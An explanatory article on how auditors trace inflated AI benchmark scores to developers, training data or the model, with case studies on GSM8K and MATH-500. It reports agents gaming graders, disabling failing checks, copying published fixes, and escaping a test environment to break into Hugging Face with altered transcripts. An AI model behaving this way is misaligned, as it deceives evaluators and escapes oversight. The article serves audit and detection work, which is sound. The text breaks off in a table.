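# Inflated AI Benchmark Scores: How Auditors Trace Them to the Developer, the Training Data or the Model

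## What an inflated score is and what an auditor must show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, governments and rival laboratories use them to judge what the model can do. Some scores overstate the model's ability. The developer may have adjusted the system until it did well on one test, the training data may have contained the test questions, or the model may have found the answers during the test. Academic groups, government institutes and leaderboard maintainers audit suspicious scores to work out which of these happened, mostly without seeing the developer's records.

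### How a benchmark produces a score

The simplest benchmark is a list of questions with an answer key. A program sends each question to the model, and a grader compares the model's reply with the key. If the answer is a number or a letter, the grader can be a few lines of code that look for a matching string. For open-ended answers, testers often use a second language model as the grader. The score is the percentage of replies that the grader marks correct. A model that had memorized the key would get full marks, the same score as a model that had worked out every answer correctly.

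Testing an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, requires more setup. Each task starts in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system with the files the task needs. Software called the harness gives the model its instructions, tools and files. The harness sends the task description, and the model replies with a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command in the container and returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches its usage limit. A grader then checks the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the grader runs the project's own tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The transcript is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and outputs.

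An automatic grader checks a stand-in for what the testers care about. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that in a coding test the evaluator wants the agent to fix the issue, while the grader rewards code that passes the unit tests. Code that passes the tests usually does fix the issue.

The score also depends on more than the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats it as the joint result of the system, the harness, the effort allowed (attempts and computing budget), the sample of tasks, and any test material that has reached the model. For example, an agent that solves half the tasks on its first try will solve more if testers count the best of ten tries. Angulo and colleagues had coders check 38 developers' reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and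 only 13% fully described the harness and the effort allowed. These details matter for an audit because an auditor who changes two of these factors at once in a rerun cannot tell which one moved the score.

### Inflation is a difference between two scores

A score is inflated when it is higher than the same system gets with a stated unfair advantage removed. The size of the inflation is the reported score minus the score under that clean condition. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, write it for agents as

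$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

where the first term is the score obtained through a shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. The second can come from a paired rerun, from a version of the test with the shortcut taken out, or from some other defensible baseline. If none of these exists, an auditor may still be able to show that the agent took a shortcut, but cannot put a number on the effect.

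The size of the inflation depends heavily on which advantage the auditor removes. Suppose an invented coding agent has a reported score of 70%. Auditors do a sealed rerun, which repeats the test with a suspected route to the answers closed. When they cut the network connection, the agent scores 62%. When they also delete the project's later history from the container, because it holds the published fixes, the agent scores 58%. They then write new tasks of the same kind, and it scores 50%. The inflation is 8, 12 or 20 points, and each figure is correct for a different comparison.

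Those comparisons are imperfect too. Cutting off the network may also stop the agent from installing software that an honest solution needs, which is why CAISI had left the internet on in its SWE-bench Verified runs. The new tasks might also be harder, which would explain some of the 20 points without any leaked answers.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) shows why this comparison needs care. Luo and Peng gave three open models questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran each question in three ways: with only the authorized material, with an added source containing the right answer, and with the same source containing a wrong answer instead. The wrong-answer run controls for the effect of adding a document, since even a useless one can change what a model does. On 135 questions, the models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the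 right answer planted than with the wrong one. That gap shows that the score follows the planted answer, but it overstates the benefit of the right answer if the wrong one lowered the models' scores. Even the scores from authorized material alone can reflect anything the models memorized in training. Planting the right answers also erased one model's lead over another. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models led the smaller by 5.0 points on authorized material but was 0.6 points behind once both had the answers, a difference too small to count as a reversal.

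What counts as an unfair advantage depends on what the test is meant to measure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that looking things up is part of the capability when an agent works on the live web. Searching can show skill in a research assistant, but it invalidates a test of whether a model can repair a bug by itself.

NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping questions secret closes only one route to an inflated score. A private genetics benchmark written from published case reports is compromised if the model trained on those reports, as is a forecasting question if the training data extends past the event. A model may also have trained on so many problems built to one template that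 a new problem on that template no longer tests reasoning. They count this last case separately because the score may be perfectly repeatable and still measure something other than reasoning.

### Three sources, and where they overlap

A developer can inflate a score by tuning to the test, which means making any choice to raise one benchmark's score. This need not involve training on the questions. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes engineering teams that look at which test tasks their agent failed and then rewrite its instructions or patch its logic accordingly. Each change looks like an ordinary improvement, but after enough of them the score measures how well the team has fitted the agent to those tasks and is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones.

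The training data can also inflate a score through contamination, which is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in that data. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, which can include public benchmarks. Test questions can also enter during later fine-tuning, or after release, when people type them into a chatbot and the developer uses those conversations in the next round of training. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as unintended overlap. That definition assumes something about intent, so it is safer to use the term for presence alone. The survey also covers cases where test material was in the training data but the score did not rise.

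The remaining source of inflation is run-time exploitation, in which the model raises its score during the test by finding the answer or by satisfying the grader without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, call the first form solution contamination, as when an agent downloads the published fix for a bug, and the second grader gaming, as when it disables the failing check. Neither requires a leak in training, so a benchmark written after the model's release is still exposed. Angulo and colleagues note that a benchmark's creators therefore cannot certify it free of this problem in advance, because exploitation depends on what the model does in a particular run.

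These categories overlap in practice. Suppose a developer buys a large collection of mathematics problems and trains on it, unaware that it includes a few hundred benchmark questions. The training data inflated the score and the developer ran the training, but nobody decided to cheat. The model and its score would have been the same if someone had noticed the questions and kept quiet. The categories also overlap when the answers are in the agent's harness, as on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, because people wrote the harness but the model reads the answers at run time.

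Sometimes an inflated score is the fault of the test's setup rather than the developer or the model. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, CAISI found that agents had exploited a configuration file that accidentally included the solution to a task.

### What an attribution has to establish

An attribution is a finding about what caused the inflation and who is responsible for it. It has to answer five questions:

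1. Was the answer available to the system, in training or during the run?
2. Did the system use it?
3. Did that change the score?
4. Who made the answer available?
5. Did they know?

Auditors often have good evidence of availability and are tempted to treat it as proof of the rest. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoid this by recording a possible route to the answers separately from a confirmed incident. If an agent has a search tool and a recognizable question, the setup shows only that it could have looked up the answer. They mark a route "unknown" when records are missing, and "closed" only when complete evidence shows that nothing could get through.

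An agent can also access hidden files or exposed answers without inflating its score. Shao and colleagues describe one agent that opens a hidden file but does not use it in its submission, and another that copies exposed answers into its submission but gets no credit for them. Neither score is inflated, even if the transcript looks bad. Conversely, a faulty grader can inflate a score by awarding marks for invalid work when the agent was not trying to exploit anything.

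To find out who made an answer available, an auditor needs to know who had access to it. Some benchmark authors plant a canary, a unique string of characters that a model is very unlikely to produce unless it trained on files containing it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same canary in its public repository and in every item of its unpublished test set. If a model reproduces the string, it may have trained on the public repository, which is ordinary contamination. But if the model's developers never had access to that repository, the string indicates that the private set leaked.

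Knowledge and intent are even harder to show. Angulo and colleagues observe that saying a model "cheated" describes an outcome without establishing the motive, and the same caution applies to developers. Forensic science has a settled way of handling this. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, separates the source of a trace from the activity that left it, and both from the offence. For a benchmark, the source question is whether a line in the submission came from the answer key, and the activity question is whether the agent opened the key and copied it. Whether anyone acted dishonestly is a question about the offence, which the guidance leaves to the court because it is beyond the remit of science. Benchmark auditors have no court to decide that question, which is one reason why it is easy for them to go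 from reporting that the answers were available to claiming that the company cheated.

### What auditors can see

| What the auditor has | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Rerunning the test, altering the questions, asking the model to complete test items it has not been shown in full | How the material reached the model |
| Token probabilities | Checking whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of test items | Whether familiar wording raised the score |
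| Weights | Running the model freely, examining its internal activity, training copies of it | What was in the original training data |
| Transcripts | Seeing which files, pages and commands an agent used before it answered | What the model had already learned in training |
| Training data | Searching for test questions and near copies | Whether the copies helped, and whether anyone noticed them |
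| Internal records | Seeing who chose the data, prompts and versions, and what they had been told | Anything nobody wrote down |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the common terms black-box for access to outputs, grey-box for access to some internal information and white-box for access to the whole system. Access to documents, data and internal test results is called "outside-the-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even white-box access usually excludes the training data. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often work with outputs alone, while a company's own staff may see everything. Outside researchers therefore tend to have the evidence least useful for establishing whether a developer knew about a leak, though they have the most reason to ask.

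Token probabilities are the numbers a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, and they tend to be higher for text the model was trained on. Most contamination detectors need these probabilities, so auditors can't use them when a company sells access to a model without disclosing the probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) offers a method that needs only outputs. In tests on 19 open models, it clearly beat earlier output-only methods and came close to some that use probabilities. Repeating questions is still no substitute for having more test items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) treats all repeated answers and rewordings of one item as a single observation, so an auditor who asks 100 questions 20 times each has 100 observations, not 2,000.

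Deeper access to the model may not always help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small detector networks for three kinds of audit and varied what each detector had access to. For catching lies by language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the improvement, and further layers added little. For measuring unfairness between groups, more data and computing power mattered more than access. Contamination was not among the three tasks, so applying these results to it is a guess. Access to the model can't show what people knew, however, because that evidence is in messages and meeting notes.

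Transcripts are the best evidence of what an agent did, and NIST encourages evaluators to share them so that third parties can look for cheating. But transcripts have limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Angulo and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts had been altered. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions. The researchers could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. Accounts still differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key.

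### Weighing evidence with a likelihood ratio

An auditor rarely sees all the evidence, so it helps to ask how much a finding should change anyone's opinion. Forensic scientists measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. Multiplying the earlier odds of the first explanation against its rival by this ratio gives the new odds.

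The numbers in this example are invented. A model's score drops sharply when auditors replace the public questions with new ones of the same kind, as researchers have done with GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The two remaining explanations are that the developer deliberately trained on the test or that the questions leaked into the training data by accident. The auditor initially considers them equally likely. A drop this large is 90% likely if the training was deliberate and 80% likely if the leak was accidental. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, so the drop raises the probability of deliberate training from 50% to 53%.

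The drop is still good evidence that a leak occurred. If a model that had never trained on the questions had only a 5% chance of showing it, the ratio between accidental leakage and no leakage would be 16, which raises a 50% probability of a leak to 94%. One experiment can therefore nearly settle whether a leak occurred while barely changing the probability that it was deliberate. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts that if the ratio will be near one whatever they observe, the method may be unable to address the issue, and that they should tell the people who commissioned the work.

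Now the auditors open the developer's harness and find concealed files of answers. Say that this is 20% likely if the developer meant to cheat and 0.2% likely if the leak was an accident. Most cheats in this example leave no such files, but the ratio is 100 all the same, because innocent developers almost never do. The odds rise to 112.5 to 1, and the probability of deliberate training to 99%. (Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, under either explanation, the drop makes the files neither more nor less likely.)

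The 99% figure assumes even starting odds. If only one developer in a hundred in this position would deliberately train on a test, the same two findings raise the probability that this one did to 53%. An auditor who reads a ratio of 100 as a 99% chance of guilt without considering the starting odds commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

It depends even more on the 0.2%, and nobody has a collection of innocent developers' harnesses to measure that figure from. If disguised answer files turned up by accident 5% of the time, perhaps because engineers leave old test material under odd names, the ratio would be 4 and the probability 82%. The Forensic Science Regulator allows experts to assign such probabilities from experience when data are missing, provided they make clear that they have done so.

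## GSM8K: fresh questions, altered questions and paraphrases

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to work out the total. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), contractors wrote the problems, other contractors solved them, and a problem entered the set only if the two answers agreed. The set has 7,473 problems for training, which developers are free to use, and 1,319 for testing, which they should keep out of training. Even the largest language models did poorly when *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, but by mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%.

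Some of that rise was legitimate. OpenAI used GSM8K's training problems to train GPT-4 and said so in its technical report. *TinyGSM* (2023) openly describes tuning to the test. GPT-3.5 wrote many problems in GSM8K's style, and training on them raised the score of Phi-1.5, a small model, from 44.6% to 68.2%. But few developers documented what they had trained on. In April 2024, Xu, Wang and colleagues tested 31 open models and concluded in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that about half may have trained on benchmark problems. The smallest Qwen model could correctly continue the text of 223 GSM8K training problems at every point they sampled. Training on those problems is allowed, and this result doesn't show whether any model's test score was inflated.

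### GSM1k, a fresh twin

Auditors can check for inflated scores with a fresh twin test, a new set of questions written to match an old benchmark in content and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built one for GSM8K, called GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on people to write and check the problems, and barred them from using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that needed a given number of steps and wrote a new one needing the same number. Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. That cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a quality check left 1,375. The remaining answers were slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, and language models make more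 mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the two sets more alike.

If GSM1k were harder than GSM8K, every model would score lower on it, contaminated or not. To check this, the team asked 19 people to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, against 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two old models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is limited evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solves under 1% of either.

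The table gives the range of drops within each family. A negative figure means that a model did better on the new questions.

| Family | Models tested | Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Gemma | 4 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
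| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

With sets of this size, a model that scores around 80% has to drop by about 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Most of the Mistral drops are smaller than that, but they are suspicious because nine of the ten models scored lower. Sibling models share training data and answered the same questions, though, so this is much weaker evidence than nine independent drops would be. The inflation was also modest. Phi-2 lost 6.3 points but still solved half of the new problems.

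Mistral Large, the company's strongest model, was the only Mistral model that did equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve school problems whether or not it has seen them before. If so, the similar scores of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on both sets are evidence that their GSM8K scores were not inflated, but only weak evidence about whether GSM8K was in their training data.

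Zhang and colleagues also looked for a more direct sign of memorization. They calculated how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test set, averaged per character so that they could compare models that split text differently. Models that found the text more probable tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 on a scale where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation. The analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which squares to only 0.13.)

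The probability a model assigns to GSM8K's text is only loosely linked to how far its score drops. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text a lower probability than any other model did, and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores dropped by 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models, whose training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, assigned the text a high probability, but their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd's score dropped by 7.2 points, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded solutions step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the questions themselves. They add that a developer could inflate a score by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark, or by choosing the version of the model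 that scores best on it.

### Changing the names and numbers

A cheaper method is the perturbation test, which reruns a benchmark's questions with changes that should not affect a system that has the skill being tested. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. One question involves 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. Its template replaces the names and numbers with variables, sets a range for each, and adds conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program then fills in new values to produce 50 versions of each question, or 5,000 in all. Every version needs the same steps as its original.

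Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing only the names had little effect, and changing the numbers had more. Either memorization or harder arithmetic would produce this pattern. A memorized answer is still right when Natalia becomes Maria but wrong when 48 becomes 52, and new numbers can also make a problem harder to calculate.

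Chance could account for much of the rest. Each model answered only 100 original questions, and 87 right out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate from 79% to 92%. Desi Ivanova and two co-authors tested each model separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Even those four may be too many, because for two of them, Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the published table gives the base model exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score as its instruction-tuned version, which looks like a copying error. Together, the models still showed a weak tendency to do worse on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a different test, which treats the score on the 100 originals as exact, but they accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's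 assumptions.

The variants were also somewhat harder. The template for the toy problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never regenerate the original problem, whose answer is 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes in plain addition and applied the error rates to this template. By their estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original, a gap of 4.5 points. The model's whole drop on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points, though the estimate covers only one template.

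*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Its analysis accounted for the template shared by each original and its 50 variants, so that differences in difficulty between templates did not blur the comparison. Eight models' scores changed significantly, before any correction for running 20 tests. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

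Brittleness is harder to rule out. A brittle model fails when the wording or layout changes, even on questions it has never seen. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples in the prompt in four different ways, and for five of the eight models the score gap between originals and variants disappeared under all four. A gap that depends so much on the prompt's layout is poor evidence of memorized questions. They note that it could reflect either shallow pattern-matching or sensitivity to formatting. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. To separate brittleness from contamination, an auditor can make the same alterations to questions written after the model was trained. If the model's score drops just as much on those, prior exposure to the originals isn't the reason.

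Finally, a flaw in the rewritten questions may be what lowers the score. Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a remark that is supposed to be irrelevant. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Models tended to use such remarks in the calculation, here by subtracting the five small kiwis, and GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp questions were never published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, which produced a similar fall. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added remark was really irrelevant, and passed only 117 of them. On those questions the drop was between 0 and 2 points, and indistinguishable from zero. A second AI judge passed 36% of the questions, compared with GPT-5.5's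 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is not sharp, but the drop disappeared on both judges' selections.

### Shuffled options and paraphrases

With multiple-choice benchmarks, auditors can instead reorder the options, which doesn't change the correct answer. Ni, Kong and colleagues use this to look for leaked questions in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2025). A program writes out a four-option question in all 24 possible orders and records the probability the model assigns to each version. If the model wasn't trained on the question, the 24 figures should be fairly close together. If one is much higher than the rest, the model was probably trained on the question with its options in that order. The method can still work when someone has shuffled the options before training, because the order with the highest figure doesn't have to be the published one. Ni and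 colleagues ranked 35 open models on four benchmarks and found the most leakage in the Qwen family.

GSM8K has no answer options, so the shuffling method cannot be used on it. Where the method does apply, it requires token probabilities, and it detects exposure without measuring its effect on the score. Some orders are also more natural than others, so a model may well prefer 10, 20, 30, 40 to 30, 10, 40, 20 without having seen the question.

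Paraphrasing works on any kind of question. Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each GSM8K problem three times without changing the reasoning. They then cut off the original and reworded texts at several points and measured how often a model produced the next five tokens (words or word fragments) exactly. In their example, a model succeeds 38.5% of the time on the original text and 21.5% on the rewordings, a relative fall of 44%, which suggests that it memorized the original wording. An auditor can also compare the model's scores on the two versions, and if it solves the published questions but fails the rewordings, the published score was inflated.

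Passing a paraphrase test does not show that a model is uncontaminated, because it may have trained on paraphrases. Suppose a model would score 75% without training on the test questions. Its developer trains it on five rewordings of every question, each with the worked solution. The model learns to connect the situation and its numbers with the answer, whatever the phrasing, and now scores 90% on both the published questions and a sixth rewording. The paraphrase test shows no gap, because the training has inflated both scores by the same 15 points. On a fresh twin of the test, the model would still score 75%.

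Researchers now deliberately contaminate models with reworded test questions to test detection methods and remedies. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes rewording all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, without changing any numbers or final answers, and using the reworded set to contaminate three open models. This contamination also happens by accident, because web text contains reworded copies of test questions.

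### ConStat and the excess drop

Both the twin test and the perturbation tests must account for new questions being harder than the old ones. An auditor can measure the difference in difficulty on other models and subtract it, rather than try to match the difficulty exactly. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) turned this into a statistical test in *ConStat*. They use "contamination" for any score that fails to carry over to similar questions, whatever the cause. A positive result therefore means that the score is inflated, but not necessarily that test questions were in the training data.

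ConStat runs a group of reference models, 20 in their experiments, on both the public benchmark and a comparison set. It fits a curve through the results, which converts a score on the comparison set into the score that an ordinary model of that standard would get on the public one. The suspect model then takes both tests. The estimated inflation is

$$\hat\delta = S_{\text{public}} - H(S_{\text{comparison}})$$

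where $S$ is the suspect's score on each set and $H$ is the curve. In their illustration, a suspect scores 60% on a comparison set that is easier than the benchmark. The curve converts this to an expected 37% on the benchmark, but the suspect gets 72%, so the estimate is 35 points. To see how far chance could have produced such a figure, ConStat repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and of the reference models.

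The reference models may themselves be contaminated. This makes the test more conservative, because a reference model with an inflated public score raises the score that the curve predicts for other models.

In this simpler, invented example of the calculation, the public set and the twin have 1,000 questions each.

| | Public set | Twin | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
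| References | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

The references lost 3 points, so the auditor puts 3 of the suspect's 8 points down to a harder twin. The excess drop is 8 − 3 = 5 points. Each of the four percentages carries some random error, and the combined standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90(0.10) + 0.82(0.18) + 0.80(0.20) + 0.77(0.23)}{1000}} \approx 0.024$$

or 2.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.7. The suspect's score is probably inflated, but the inflation could be trivial or nearly 10 points. With 250 questions per set the margin would double and the interval would include zero.

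This calculation treats the references as a single model and the four scores as independent. All the models actually answer the same questions, and comparing them question by question usually narrows the interval. The choice of references, however, adds uncertainty. If a different and equally reasonable group had lost 4 points instead of 3, the excess would be 4 and the interval would run from about −0.7 to 8.7. Subtracting a flat 3 points is also a simplification, because models of different strength may lose different amounts on a harder set. ConStat's curve is meant to account for those differences.

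Auditors can compare a model's benchmark score with its score on a rewording of the benchmark, new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. A model that learned the exact text does badly on rewordings. A model trained on paraphrases may handle rewordings but fail on new questions. A model whose developer tuned it to GSM8K's style with look-alike problems may do well on new questions in that style but worse than expected on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues are careful with this last comparison because two benchmarks always differ in other ways too.

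The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 usable models that had been deliberately contaminated, 46 with the benchmarks' actual text and 15 with rephrased versions. Using new questions, ConStat caught 98% of the 61. Using reworded questions, it caught 89% of the models trained on the actual text. The paper also reports substantial inflation in published models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B and Yi-34B.

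### Tests on newer models

GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024 and earlier. The best of these already scored near full marks on GSM8K, which leaves a stronger model little room to show a drop. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so an auditor can't assume later models weren't trained on it. Newer tests of the same kind mostly use other tasks.

The largest recent drops come from coding. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats an experiment with MaxxBench, which takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and changes the requirements or the starting code, along with the tests that grade the result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are larger than any in the GSM1k results, but the altered tasks may be harder, and the experiment has no trusted reference models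 to show by how much. Kimi fell only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek, a difference well within chance for 89 tasks. Either both models' original scores are inflated by a similar amount, or much of the drop comes from harder tasks.

GSM8K test questions still leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also counts how many test questions four recent base models (models that have not yet had chat training) write out in full, with the answer, without being shown the question. For GSM8K, the share is 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, 4.4% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, 5.1% for Hy3-preview-Base and 80.1% for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. ERNIE's score of 91.2% falls to 17.2% if every leaked question counts as wrong. The true inflation is probably much smaller than 74 points, since a model can often solve a school problem it has also memorized. Testing the model on a fresh twin of GSM8K would give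 a better estimate.

Other results are mixed. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced all the names and concepts in ProntoQA, a logic benchmark, changing "animal" to "angel", for example. Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well as on the original, while the much smaller Falcon3 10B did significantly worse. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden parts of newly generated problems less often than those of existing benchmark problems. This suggests that the models partly remember the existing problems, though the new ones may also be less predictable.

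*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes a stronger claim about four small models. A contamination detector flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of GSM8K items, depending on the model, and none in a version that gives the arithmetic operators new meanings. The paper concludes that memorized text is the only remaining explanation. That conclusion is too strong, because redefining the operators changes the task as well as the text. The detector checks whether adding other items from the same benchmark to the prompt makes the model less confident. Examples that demonstrate an unfamiliar rule would help any model, so the detector might have flagged nothing in the altered version whether or not the models had memorized the originals.

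### Why a drop cannot show intent

A large excess drop on a well-matched twin doesn't show whether the exposure was deliberate, even when auditors have ruled out brittleness and bad rewrites, because the same training on the same text produces the same model regardless of why the text was there.

Deliberate and accidental exposure might differ in how often the questions appear in the training data. Someone who wanted a higher score might repeat them many times, which would tend to enlarge the drop. But popular questions can also be repeated unintentionally, because many copies accumulate on the web. A developer who expected an audit would have good reason to train on paraphrases and would then pass a paraphrase test, while a careless competitor with one stray copy of the original file in its data might fail.

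## Qwen2.5 on MATH-500: asking the model to complete test questions

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program rewards the correct answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program with a coin flip, so wrong answers were as likely to be rewarded as right ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, this way and tested it on MATH-500, which consists of 500 competition problems from a public benchmark released in 2021. Its score rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead added 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from random rewards or got worse.

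A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so whatever raised the score must have been in Qwen already. It might have been unused skill or memory of the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether Qwen had memorized the questions.

### Completing and answering a truncated question

A memorization probe tests whether a model can reproduce benchmark material that is missing from its prompt. Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question and let it continue. They measured the completion rate, which is the share of questions for which the model wrote the missing part word for word, and the answer accuracy, which is the share for which the continuation contained the right final answer.

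One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed the opening with a different question, about divisors, and answered that one.

Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases (273 out of 500) and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Some endings are easy to guess because competition problems share stock phrases, and Llama's 3.8% roughly indicates how many. Guessing can't account for 273 exact completions, so Qwen almost certainly trained on the questions or on very close copies. It may well have trained on more than 273 of them, since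 a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it.

The answer accuracy is weaker evidence. In the example above, Qwen reconstructed the question before answering it, so it may have worked out the answer instead of recalling it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the full questions. If it solved the reconstructed questions at the same rate, it would answer about 39% of the truncated ones correctly (0.546 × 0.722). The other 14 points could come from memorized answers, lucky guesses, or endings with the right meaning but slightly different wording.

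Llama's 2.4% is also a poor baseline for this probe, because Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the full questions under the same settings. The chat-trained version, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Qwen's 53.6% is still far above 15.0%, but the gap is smaller than when the baseline is 2.4%.

### Release dates and a second model as controls

A model might complete more questions from one benchmark than from another only because those questions are more predictable. Comparing benchmarks from before and after the model's release helps check for this, as does running a second model on both benchmarks. The table gives the share of questions each model completed exactly.

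| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
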